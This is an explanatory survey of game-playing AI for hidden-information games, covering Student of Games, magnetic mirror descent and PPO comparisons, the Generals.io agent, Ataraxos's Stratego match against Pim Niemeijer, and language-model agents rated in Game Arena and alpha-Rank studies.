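In poker, Student of Games narrowly beat Slumbot, the strongest program that was freely available to play against. The paper describes the ±3 error on the margin as a 95% confidence interval in the text but as one standard error in the table caption. Even if it is a standard error, the 95% interval would be about 1 to 13, so the win is probably real. ReBeL beat Slumbot by six times as much, and Supremus, a faster program based on DeepStack, won by even more.

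Beating Slumbot is also weak evidence that Student of Games plays close to equilibrium. Moravčík and colleagues tested the 2016 version of Slumbot with local best response, a program that looks for profitable replies to a known strategy, assuming nobody will bet again. Local best response won 4,020 milli-big-blinds per hand, more than five times what a player loses by folding every hand. The same kind of attack lost 434 ± 9 milli-big-blinds per hand against Student of Games. This is more reassuring than the win over Slumbot, although a stronger attack might still succeed.

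Scotland Yard fits the design best. A team of detectives chases the fugitive Mr. X around a map of London, seeing which kind of transport he uses but only occasionally where he is. The players need to plan many moves ahead, as in chess, and also to reason about what the other side knows. PimBot, the best earlier program, combines a form of the random-simulation search common in Go programs with rules of thumb written for Scotland Yard. Student of Games won 55% of 2,000 matches against PimBot, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, even when PimBot ran 10 million simulations per move.

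Simulation search can do well in games with hidden information without approaching an equilibrium. Schmid and colleagues found that a standard version for such games remained exploitable by 465 milli-big-blinds per hand in Leduc poker.

Student of Games was the best program in one of the four games, and specialists beat it in the others. Schmid and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search is more efficient than CFR when nothing is hidden, and that Student of Games gives up some strength for generality, a trade-off they accepted knowingly. AlphaZero can't play poker soundly, and Libratus would need new simplifications and much more work to play Go at all. But someone who wants the strongest player of one particular game has little reason to choose Student of Games.

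### The cost of listing every possibility

Like the poker programs, Student of Games has to list every information state that fits the public state. In both poker and Scotland Yard, the list is short enough that the program can feed it into a network many times during each search. In Scotland Yard, for example, Mr. X can be in at most 199 places on the map.

A computer that read a billion billion entries per second would need over 40 million years to read the list of one player's possible opening deployments in Stratego. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues report the same limit for ReBeL, citing Recon Chess, a chess variant in which players get only glimpses of the opponent's pieces and share very little public information.

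Schmid and colleagues list two further weaknesses: the bet sizes in poker are picked by hand, and training takes a large amount of computation. To address the main problem, they propose a generative model that would sample plausible hidden states, so the program could search the sample instead of the full list. The later Stratego program Ataraxos also searches with a learned model of what the opponent may be hiding.

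## Do these algorithms outperform ordinary reinforcement learning?

Researchers developed methods like PSRO and R-NaD partly because they believed ordinary reinforcement learning fails when an agent trains against itself in a game with hidden information. Since 2022, several experiments have cast doubt on this belief. In most of them, a well-tuned policy gradient method that rewards the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random did at least as well as the specialised methods.

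The belief was reasonable, because naive self-play tends to cycle through strategies. But the remedies also have drawbacks. PSRO is slow to train, and when CFR learns from sampled games, it has to weight each game according to how likely it was, which makes its estimates noisy in long games. Rudolph and colleagues say that policy gradient methods nevertheless appeared in the literature only as weak baselines, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training single agents.

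Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, reported a typical result of this kind. They trained agents for 10 million steps on two games in which players cannot see each other's moves, then trained a new opponent to beat each finished agent. A score of 1 means that the opponent won every game:

| Agent | Hidden-move Hex | Hidden-move tic-tac-toe |
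|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.20 | 0.15 |

PPO ended up easier to beat than an agent that moves at random. However, the researchers tuned only their own algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, and ran the other two with default settings, so the table doesn't show whether PPO did badly because of the algorithm itself or because of its settings.

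### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent is a policy gradient method with two restraints. At each information state, it replaces the current policy $\pi_t$ with

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q_t(a)] - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

The first term favours actions with a high estimated payoff $q_t(a)$. The second penalises distance from a fixed policy $\rho$, called the magnet, which usually gives every action the same probability. The third penalises distance from the current policy, so that a single update can't change too much. The settings $\alpha$ and $\eta$ control the pull of the magnet and the size of the step. With a table of probabilities, the maximum has an exact formula:

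$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\, \rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

In matching pennies, the magnet makes the players' strategies spiral toward the equilibrium instead of away from it. If both players are close to the equilibrium and $\eta = 0.1$, each update without the magnet increases their distance from it by about 0.5%. With a uniform magnet and $\alpha = 0.2$, each update reduces the distance by about 1.5%.

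The policy stops changing when $\pi(a) \propto \rho(a)\, e^{q(a)/\alpha}$, which is also the fixed point of one round of R-NaD with penalty strength $\alpha$. Marc Lanctot of DeepMind helped create magnetic mirror descent, which Rudolph and colleagues list among the methods inspired by DeepMind's 2020 paper on regularisation. That paper also led to R-NaD.

Sokota and colleagues proved that, with a fixed magnet, the method converges exponentially fast to a compromise between the magnet and the equilibrium. This holds in matrix games, and in sequential games if the method works with whole sequences of actions. The proof does not cover the version that neural networks use, which updates each information state separately.

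To get closer to the equilibrium itself, the researchers tried gradually reducing $\alpha$ and, separately, moving the magnet slowly toward the current policy, much as R-NaD updates its reference. On four small games, both versions performed about as well as CFR or better, although an improved form of CFR did best. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 rounds, while the algorithm from the 2020 paper needed 200,000.

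### How close this is to PPO

PPO with an entropy bonus has counterparts to all three terms. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and the bonus rewards the agent for keeping it high. If the magnet is uniform over $n$ actions, then

$$-\alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \alpha H(\pi) - \alpha \log n,$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy. Since $\alpha \log n$ is a constant, the pull of a uniform magnet is exactly an entropy bonus.

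PPO limits its step size by clipping instead of using a penalty. With a clipping setting of 0.1, raising an action's probability from 0.20 to more than 0.22 does not increase the objective any further. Rudolph and colleagues could therefore turn their PPO code into magnetic mirror descent by adding one penalty term.

Because of this similarity, they hypothesize that, in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, well-tuned policy gradient methods of this general type do at least as well as deep learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. They call this the policy gradient hypothesis.

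They suspected that earlier researchers had made PPO look bad by using too small an entropy bonus. Seven popular software libraries, including OpenSpiel, set it between 0 and 0.01, but values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results in the new experiments. According to the fixed-point formula, if one of two actions seems better by 0.1, a policy with a bonus of 0.01 would favour it by about 22,000 to 1, which is practically deterministic and easy to exploit. With a bonus of 0.1, the odds would be only 2.7 to 1.

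### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the five games in their exp-a-spiel package: Liar's Dice, and two versions each of hidden-move tic-tac-toe and hidden-move Hex. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another in the standard versions, but loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

They compared seven algorithms. Three were policy gradient methods: PPO, magnetic mirror descent, and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO that trains its policy and its value estimates in alternating phases. The others were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, R-NaD and ESCHER, a neural version of CFR.

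The researchers tested 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm, or 350 in total. They generated these by multiplying most default values by random powers of two, from one eighth to eight. They trained every combination three times on every game, for 10 million steps each time. Then they took the five best combinations for each algorithm and game and trained them again from ten new random starting points, so that the result would not depend on a lucky first run. The first stage took 5,250 runs and the second took 1,750. Together they used more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

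None of the four specialised methods outperformed the policy gradient methods, which were roughly level with one another. ESCHER did badly on every game. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes matched or approached the policy gradient methods but usually fell short. PSRO was largely uncompetitive, though some of its runs found an exact equilibrium on standard hidden-move Hex, where the first player doesn't need to randomise. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

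On standard hidden-move tic-tac-toe, half of the PSRO settings had an exploitability of at least 0.99, and only a tenth got below 0.79. On abrupt hidden-move Hex, those figures were 1.00 and 0.75. Giving PSRO more practice games for each new policy made its best results worse. Rudolph and colleagues measured an exploitability of about 0.14 and 0.20 for their version of magnetic mirror descent on the same two games. They used trained opponents for these two measurements, so a perfect opponent might have won more.

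Even the better results are far from a solution, whereas table-based discounted CFR got down to 0.001 on abrupt hidden-move Hex after 512 iterations. If a game is small enough for a table, CFR and its variants are still the better choice.

### How much the comparison settles

The comparison is strong evidence that PPO shouldn't be dismissed, but weaker evidence against the alternatives. Two of the researchers, Samuel Sokota and Zico Kolter, also created magnetic mirror descent, and the team had predicted that the rival methods would lose. The team acknowledges that readers should scrutinise how it tuned those methods, and it published its code and the results of every run.

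They also say that they have not established that the hypothesis is true. The study used a narrow range of games and included only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. In preliminary tests, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps. The 10-million-step limit could hurt PSRO in particular, because it has to divide its steps among many policies.

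Exploitability measures only part of what PSRO is for. PSRO produces a set of policies that researchers can analyse with alpha-Rank or use to model an unfamiliar opponent, whereas a single PPO run produces one policy. The hypothesis also doesn't cover general-sum games.

R-NaD's poor performance in large games seems to come from its learning rule, neural replicator dynamics. *NashPG*, by researchers in Singapore and Sydney, tests a version of R-NaD that replaces this rule with PPO but keeps the changing reference policy. The replacement sometimes made results worse on Kuhn and Leduc poker, but on larger games it closed much of the gap to the paper's own algorithm, which also combines PPO with a changing reference. DeepMind's idea of repeatedly updating the reference therefore still looks sound.

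To make the comparison fairer, the same study used PPO to train the new policies in PSRO and neural fictitious self-play. These algorithms still often learned more slowly, and in some games they never caught up.

### Later tests

Other researchers have since repeated parts of the comparison on different games, with mixed results. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) tests several algorithms on a small auction game. PPG came very close to equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0.0007. PPO averaged 0.031 but varied a lot between runs, and neural fictitious self-play was still at 1.16 when training ended. These figures are for policies averaged over the last part of training, so they don't show that the final policy would do as well. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) also uses averages for this kind of game, arguing that the latest policy keeps circling the equilibrium.

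*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes a game with a continuous range of actions in which PSRO got closer to the equilibrium than the policy gradient method did. The policy gradient method could mix only a fixed number of bell curves, while PSRO added another in every round.

None of the methods worked well in the video game Street Fighter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a newly trained opponent beat finished agents trained by PSRO or by independent PPO learners between 88% and 97% of the time, depending on the side of the screen.

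*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that the games in the original comparison require little exploration. An agent that plays at random will finish a game of tic-tac-toe and find out who won, but in a long game it may almost never reach a win. The paper proposes starting some training games from positions in existing data. It still trains the agents with a regularised policy gradient method, so it questions how far the benchmark results extend but does not argue for a return to PSRO or CFR.

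Policy gradient methods have also improved. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identify a source of noise in PPO that gets worse in games with hidden information. Suppose the second player in matching pennies chooses heads half of the time. Either choice by the first player is then worth 0 on average, but PPO's usual estimate is +1 or −1, depending on what the second player chose. Their version of PPO trains a network to estimate the value of every action, then averages over what the second player might have done, which gives 0.

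On three of the large benchmark games, this reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent. Those tuned versions had improved on the results in the original comparison, which Farina co-wrote.

Poker is a harder test because the best programs search during play. Fan and Farina's agent doesn't search, but it beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 milli-big-blinds per hand over a million hands, after about 63 hours of training on four graphics processors. Fan and Farina don't consider this a decisive win. The margin falls between those of Student of Games and ReBeL, which both search, though the three agents may not have faced the same version of Slumbot. *BluffJAX* (2026) tested agents without search that combined neural fictitious self-play with PPO or another standard algorithm. They usually failed to break even against ReBeL, despite training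 on twice as many samples.

### Plain self-play in a strategy game

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, applied the simple approach to a much larger game. Their agent uses neither CFR nor search, although Martin Schmid had earlier led the work on Student of Games, which relies on both.

In Generals.io, two players move armies around a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Players see only their own territory and the cells next to it, plus each side's total land and army size. Both move simultaneously every half second.

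The agent learned by PPO with an entropy bonus, playing only against its current self. It did not imitate human games, and its only reward was for winning or losing. Because an untrained agent would almost never find a distant enemy general, training began with the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart, and the distance gradually increased to at least 17. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

The researchers then entered the agent on the game's public ladder for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, by 32 to 18. The result against shimatetsu is less certain, since it is consistent with a true win rate of 51%. Some of the agent's advantage may come from speed, because it can choose a move every half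 second without tiring.

Two additions to standard PPO helped. The first was training on only the quarter of moves that had turned out much better or much worse than expected, which doubled the number of updates in a given time. The second was playing with a running average of the network's weights. From early in training, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one, by a mean of 65 Elo points. The researchers say they don't fully understand why averaging the weights helps, and it is different from the averaging of policies that makes CFR converge.

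One part of the network seems to track where the enemy general might be, though nobody trained it to do this. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, this part focused on the correct 3-by-3 block of cells 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues say they haven't shown the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

The agent also beat an earlier program, zero v3, by 22 games to 1. That program had learned from expert games, extra rewards and a small population of opponents, so none of these is necessary for superhuman play in Generals.io. They might still speed up training. In a smaller experiment, agents trained with extra rewards were 150 Elo points ahead of those trained without them after one day, and 90 points ahead after two. Straka and colleagues did not train a PSRO agent with the same resources, so their result doesn't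 show whether a population of opponents would have made the agent stronger or harder to exploit.

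## How did a later system beat the best human at Stratego?

In 2025, a program called Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Its training resembles the policy gradient methods in the last section, and unlike DeepNash, it also searches before each move. Sokota and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford released a preprint about it in November 2025, and *Nature* published the paper on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

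### Learning in smaller and smaller steps

Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, without human games. As in magnetic mirror descent, a penalty pulled its policy towards a fixed random policy, the magnet, and other restraints limited the size of each update. The main idea was to reduce the penalty's strength and the size of the updates together.

Matching pennies shows why the step size $\eta$ and the magnet's strength $\alpha$ are linked. Near the equilibrium, magnetic mirror descent spirals inwards only if $\eta$ is less than about twice $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each update brings the players 1.5% closer to the equilibrium. If only $\alpha$ drops to 0.02, each update takes them 0.3% further away. If $\eta$ also drops to 0.01, they move closer again, but only by about 0.015% per update. An accurate final policy needs a weak magnet and therefore small steps, but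 using them from the start would take far too long.

In round $n$ of training, the penalty on Ataraxos's moves had strength $0.05/n^{0.3}$. Training lasted about 42,000 rounds, so the strength fell from 0.05 to 0.002. Suppose one move's chance of winning is half a percentage point higher than another's. If the policy fully adapted to the penalty, the better move would be about 1.2 times as likely as the other at the start and about 130 times as likely at the end. The learning rate stayed constant for about the first 2,300 rounds, then gradually fell to a twentieth of its initial value.

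The program's play remained underdeveloped when the researchers reduced the penalty too cautiously, but when they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly and soon lost most of its randomness. After that it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

### Two networks that learn together

One network arranges the 40 pieces before the game and another moves them. The setup network places the pieces one at a time, row by row, and its setups determine which positions the move network learns from. Game results train both networks, but the two need different training methods. The setup network learns from final results alone and keeps a constant learning rate, while the move network also uses its own estimates of who is winning.

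In one test, the researchers replaced the setup network with random setups, and the program improved much less. Random setups are weak, and they also made the move network worse at predicting where its opponents keep their pieces.

Ataraxos uses two of the additions that helped in Generals.io. It trains only on the quarter of moves whose outcomes differed most from its predictions, which made each training round about 2.5 times faster. This also improved the final result, but the researchers don't know why. In matches, the program uses a running average of the network's weights, which made results vary less between training runs.

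Ataraxos had no human games to learn from, but people designed its input to help it. The network receives 455 grids describing the board, plus 32 more for recent moves. Many of these record clues that a human player would look for, such as which enemy pieces a hidden piece has chased, run away from or declined to attack. The researchers also wrote a simulator that runs on graphics processors and makes millions of moves per second. Anyone applying the method to a new game would have to do comparable work.

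### Guessing the hidden pieces

Student of Games has to list everything each player could be holding, which is impossible in Stratego. Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers, told Zewe that methods designed for poker could not possibly handle so many possibilities. Ataraxos works with a small sample of them instead.

The sample comes from a third network, the belief network. After training the other two, the researchers had them play more games and trained the belief network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what one player could see. They checked its predictions against the true positions in the simulator. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can avoid, for example, predicting a second Marshal.

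These guesses are accurate only if the opponent plays roughly as Ataraxos would. People play differently, so the researchers used dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to help the network handle unfamiliar positions.

### Search as one more learning step

Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It draws a set of possible boards from the belief network. With 20 legal moves, it draws about 50.
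2. It tries every legal move on every board, then lets the move network play both sides until 40 moves have passed. This makes about 1,000 simulated continuations.
3. It uses the network's estimate of who is winning at the end of each continuation, and averages these estimates for each legal move.
4. It updates its policy for the current position and picks a move at random from the new policy.

The update is a single step of magnetic mirror descent. If $\hat q(a)$ is the average estimate for move $a$, $\rho$ the magnet and $\pi$ the move network's policy, the new policy is

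$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a) \propto \left[e^{\hat q(a)}\, \rho(a)^{\alpha}\, \pi(a)^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

with $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.02$. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, the magnet treats them equally, and the search rates the second move 0.02 higher on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. The probability of the second move rises from 40% to 63%.

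With $\beta = 0$, the search would ignore the network's policy and favour the second move by about 22,000 to 1. That would be reckless, because the simulated continuations assume that the opponent plays exactly like the move network. Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search contributes:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
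| 10 moves deep instead of 40 | 2189 |
| 200 continuations instead of 1,000 | 2189 |
| No magnet | 2174 |
| Boards drawn as if the opponent had played at random | 2148 |
| No penalty for leaving the network's policy ($\beta = 0$) | 1733 |

The full search adds 123 points, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the network alone. Without the penalty for leaving the network's policy, search is much worse than no search. The belief network's contribution is less certain. Replacing its guesses lowered the result by 70 points, but each figure has a margin of error of around 40 points.

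The search takes about 1.26 seconds per move on one graphics processor, which is faster than people play. Because the search imitates one learning step, extra computation can improve it only up to a point. The researchers suggest borrowing ideas from *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026), whose methods reached superhuman play in Fog of War chess, a version of chess with hidden information.

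### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships, tying the record, and 15 Dutch championships. He has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. George Franka, who has played in every world championship since 1997, calls him "the best Stratego player ever."

The match took place on Strategus, the main website for competitive Stratego, and lasted three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare between games. Each side had 15 minutes per game plus three seconds per move. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, for a total of $1,300.

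He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so if he found a weakness, he could exploit it in every remaining game. Vincent de Boer, the former world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. It still scored 85%, counting draws as half a win. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, says that margins between top players are usually very small because everybody has to take risks.

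Luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. If the games had been independent and the players equally strong, a result this lopsided would have had a probability of about 0.00026. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer changed his approach during the match, but his attempts to adapt should have made the match harder for Ataraxos. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* is a public archive of all 20 games.

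The researchers then took the program to the 2025 Stratego World Championship, where it won 38 of 40 games against attendees. These opponents played in a wider range of styles, though most presumably had little chance to study the program.

Twenty games against a person looking for weaknesses are a better test of exploitability than brief encounters with unsuspecting opponents, but still a limited one. The researchers did not report training a program specifically to beat Ataraxos, and such a program could play millions of games to find a flaw.

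### How Ataraxos plays

Ataraxos surrounds its Flag with Bombs only about two thirds of the time. It often hides the Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It also places strong pieces and Bombs near the front more often than people do. Players found its setups less predictable than human ones and its movements harder to read.

It uses some bluffs less often than people do but tries others that they consider far too risky. It tends to save its Scouts until late in the game. When it is losing, it stalls and harasses the opponent, which some players find rude. It is willing to take an early draw if it would lose more than it gained by making progress, as it did in the eleventh game against Niemeijer. Players said it always seemed lucky. A program that places its pieces well and estimates its opponent's pieces accurately would also seem lucky.

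### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

The researchers trained separate versions of Ataraxos for three other games. In Barrage Stratego, each side has eight pieces and luck matters more, so each series lasted 50 games. Each of the three opponents had won the Barrage world championship twice.

| Opponent | World rank | Search | Ataraxos wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | no | 29 | 17 | 4 |
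| Sébastien Crot | 3 | no | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | no | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The first three series used no search because the belief network was still training. The policy network beat Niemeijer only narrowly. With search, the program's score against him rose from 55% to 67%, even though he had by then played 50 games against a program with the same setups and a similar style.

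In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to play cards in order, and each can see everybody's cards except their own. Ataraxos set new records for every number of players, with average scores between 24.41 and 24.86 out of 25. Search helped most with five players, where it raised the share of perfect games from 27% to 58%. However, Ataraxos was playing with copies of itself. As the laser tag experiments showed, agents that cooperate well with familiar partners can do badly with strangers, so the records don't show how well Ataraxos would play with people.

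Dou dizhu is a popular Chinese card game in which two "peasants" team up against a "landlord". Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, previously the best program, by an average score of 0.199 (zero is an even match). Without search, it won by 0.152. Against the policy network, search improved the peasants' score by 0.12 and the landlord's by 0.095. The researchers suggest that search is especially useful to the peasants because they have to coordinate, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

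The system also outperformed top human players in Barrage Stratego, but in Hanabi and dou dizhu the researchers compared it only with earlier programs. Zewe's statement that it outperformed top human players in other games too is therefore true of only one of these three. The Hanabi and dou dizhu results still show that the method can work outside two-player zero-sum games, where the convergence theory of magnetic mirror descent does not apply.

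### Ataraxos and DeepNash compared

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | about 5.5 billion | about 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's processors for 2 to 3 months | 16 Nvidia H100s for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Search during play | none | about 1,000 continuations per move |
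| Main test against people | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Niemeijer |
| World championship demonstration | 19 wins and 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins and 2 losses (2025) |

The cost for DeepNash is approximate because its training time comes from the memory of one of its creators. Both estimates cover only the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments. By these estimates, DeepNash cost several hundred times as much to train as Ataraxos. Faster code accounts for part of the difference, but Ataraxos also needed about a thirtieth as many games.

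The two systems faced very different human opponents. Perolat and colleagues presented DeepNash's 84% win rate on Gravon as a result against expert players. Sokota and colleagues reply that most players had left the site by 2022 and that its final ranking for that year lists only 25. They say DeepNash's opponents were far below the top level and didn't know they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed. This criticism comes from a rival team, but DeepNash's later results support it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Niemeijer.

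Matches against other programs would not have revealed this gap. Ataraxos won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each of five older Stratego programs, and DeepNash had won slightly more often against the same five.

Ataraxos and DeepNash never played each other. The Ataraxos team asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever was needed, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The comparison is therefore based on their results against people, especially Niemeijer. The code for the Stratego version of Ataraxos is public, so researchers can test their own programs against it.

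### What came from DeepMind's work

Ataraxos uses a penalty to stabilise self-play, an idea that came partly from DeepMind, through magnetic mirror descent. The combination of self-play and search has a longer history, which includes DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

Ataraxos drops the rest of DeepNash's training method. It keeps the same reference policy and reduces that policy's influence, whereas R-NaD repeatedly replaces its reference policy. It uses clipped updates like those of PPO instead of neural replicator dynamics. Because it trains on games its networks have only just played, it doesn't need DeepNash's v-trace corrections for outdated data.

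Ataraxos doesn't use PSRO or any other method that relies on a population of opponents either. To check for cycles, the researchers played 22 snapshots from its training run against each other, with 2,000 games for most pairs. Later snapshots generally beat earlier ones. Alpha-Rank was designed to rank agents from tables like this, even when the results contain cycles, but it would add little here because progress was so steady.

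It is harder to say which change mattered most, because the researchers removed parts of Ataraxos one at a time without retuning the rest. They also didn't train R-NaD, DeepNash's learning rule, with their own simulator and networks, and it might have done much better with the same engineering.

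## Have these tools been applied to language-model agents?

Ataraxos needed a separate training run for each game it played, but a language-model agent (a large language model that acts over several steps towards a goal) can attempt any game that someone can describe to it in words. Researchers have tested such agents on games from OpenSpiel, ranked them with alpha-Rank, and used equilibrium solvers to guide what the agents write in a negotiation. Researchers have also used a language model inside PSRO to write the strategies.

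### Games as tests

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), a DeepMind paper, uses OpenSpiel as the engine for its tests. A program describes the position in text, the model replies, and the program turns the reply into a move. The score therefore depends on the model, the prompt, and the code that interprets the reply. The paper names GTBench and GameBench, both from 2024, as similar tests.

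The largest test of this kind is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched in 2025. It began with chess, and Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles played in conversation. By November 2026, 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had played 147,015 matches in ten games, as Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report. These are the five models with the highest overall ratings:

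| Model | All games | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Hidden-move Hex | Bargaining | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | 0 | 515 | 317 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1,372 | 613 | 440 | 244 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | 907 | 282 | 252 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 716 | 241 | 246 | 439 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1,245 | 488 | 458 | 274 | 412 |

The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo to predict results from rating differences. The weakest model in each game has a rating of 0, and the overall rating gives every game equal weight. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the runner-up by 63 points, so it should score about 59% against it. The poker results stop in early October and therefore leave out the newest models.

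Yet Gemini 4 Carbon came last of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game about completing squares, although it generated more text per move there than any other model. An overall rating can't show a weakness in one particular game. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each model is equally strong in all games.

The ratings also measure the models only against one another, so GPT-6 Astra's 439 in poker doesn't indicate how much a perfect opponent, or even Slumbot, would win from it.

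In Bargaining, players negotiate over books, hats and basketballs, a game that DeepMind's PSRO agents had earlier played with people. Game Arena records each match only as a win, a draw or a loss. If the higher score wins, a deal worth 5 to one side and 4 to the other is a win for the first, while a deal worth 8 to each is a draw, the same as no deal. This scoring rewards beating the partner, and in the earlier experiment the agents chosen for competing well did worst with people.

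Testing language models this way is expensive. A poker match lasts 100 hands, and poker took about $1.04 million of the $1.44 million spent on the ten games. At the launch, the organisers planned more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. They now use a scheduler that lowers the number of matches for a pair once there is more than 95% confidence about which model is stronger. For example, 98% confidence lowers a target of 100 matches to 78.

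Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models played 6,120 games. With only 1,462 of those games, the scheduler identified the same top five every time. Spreading the same number of games evenly identified them 54.5% of the time.

### Alpha-Rank and its rivals

Alpha-Rank has been less popular than Bradley–Terry for comparing language models, but a few researchers have used it. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) applied it to MixTalk, a persuasion game. In one version, a sender knows the facts about a used car and writes a description that may exaggerate or leave things out. A receiver can pay to check a few claims and then estimates the facts. The sender gains mainly from a flattering estimate, and the receiver from an accurate one. Five language models played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing.

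When there were 12 facts, the payoff table had a deterministic equilibrium, with Kimi K2 Thinking as the sender and Gemini 3 Flash as the receiver. With 24 facts, it had a cycle:

- With Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender, Gemini was a better receiver than GPT-5 mini.
- With Gemini as the receiver, Kimi was a better sender than Grok.
- With Kimi as the sender, GPT-5 mini was a better receiver than Gemini.
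- With GPT-5 mini as the receiver, Grok was a better sender than Kimi.

(The paper's own list leaves out the pairing of Kimi and Gemini, but the cycle needs it, because otherwise both players would have to switch at once.)

Mahmud and colleagues say alpha-Rank independently confirmed the cycle. But it used the same payoff table, so it can't rule out noise as the cause. The differences were small. On a scale from −1 to 1, Gemini averaged 0.57 as a receiver and GPT-5 mini 0.56.

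*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) also runs alpha-Rank on a tournament between language-model agents. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applies a related evolutionary model to a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. A single Qwen3-235B agent among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents earned 20.6, more than the 18.75 that the Claude agents earned among themselves. Although Qwen did well while it was rare, it could still fail once there were more copies of it. Its chance of taking over was 21% in a population of six and practically zero in a population of 30.

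Adding a near-copy can also distort ratings by changing how alpha-Rank or Elo orders everything else, as with the second Rock in rock-paper-scissors. Language models come in many similar versions, and users submit many similar prompts. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats evaluation as a game in which three players choose the models and the prompts, and rates each model at an equilibrium. Exact copies don't affect these ratings. When the researchers added up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts that were unfavourable to some models, the equilibrium ratings changed only gradually, while the Elo ratings became increasingly skewed.

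*Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends this protection against copies to games with any number of players, whose interests may partly conflict and partly align. Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard also lists an "Equilibrium Rating" for each model.

### Solving a conversation

Game-theoretic solvers are hard to apply to conversation because they need a finite list of actions, while a negotiator can write any sentence. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines each action as an instruction, such as "use an assertive tone", and the language model generates the wording.

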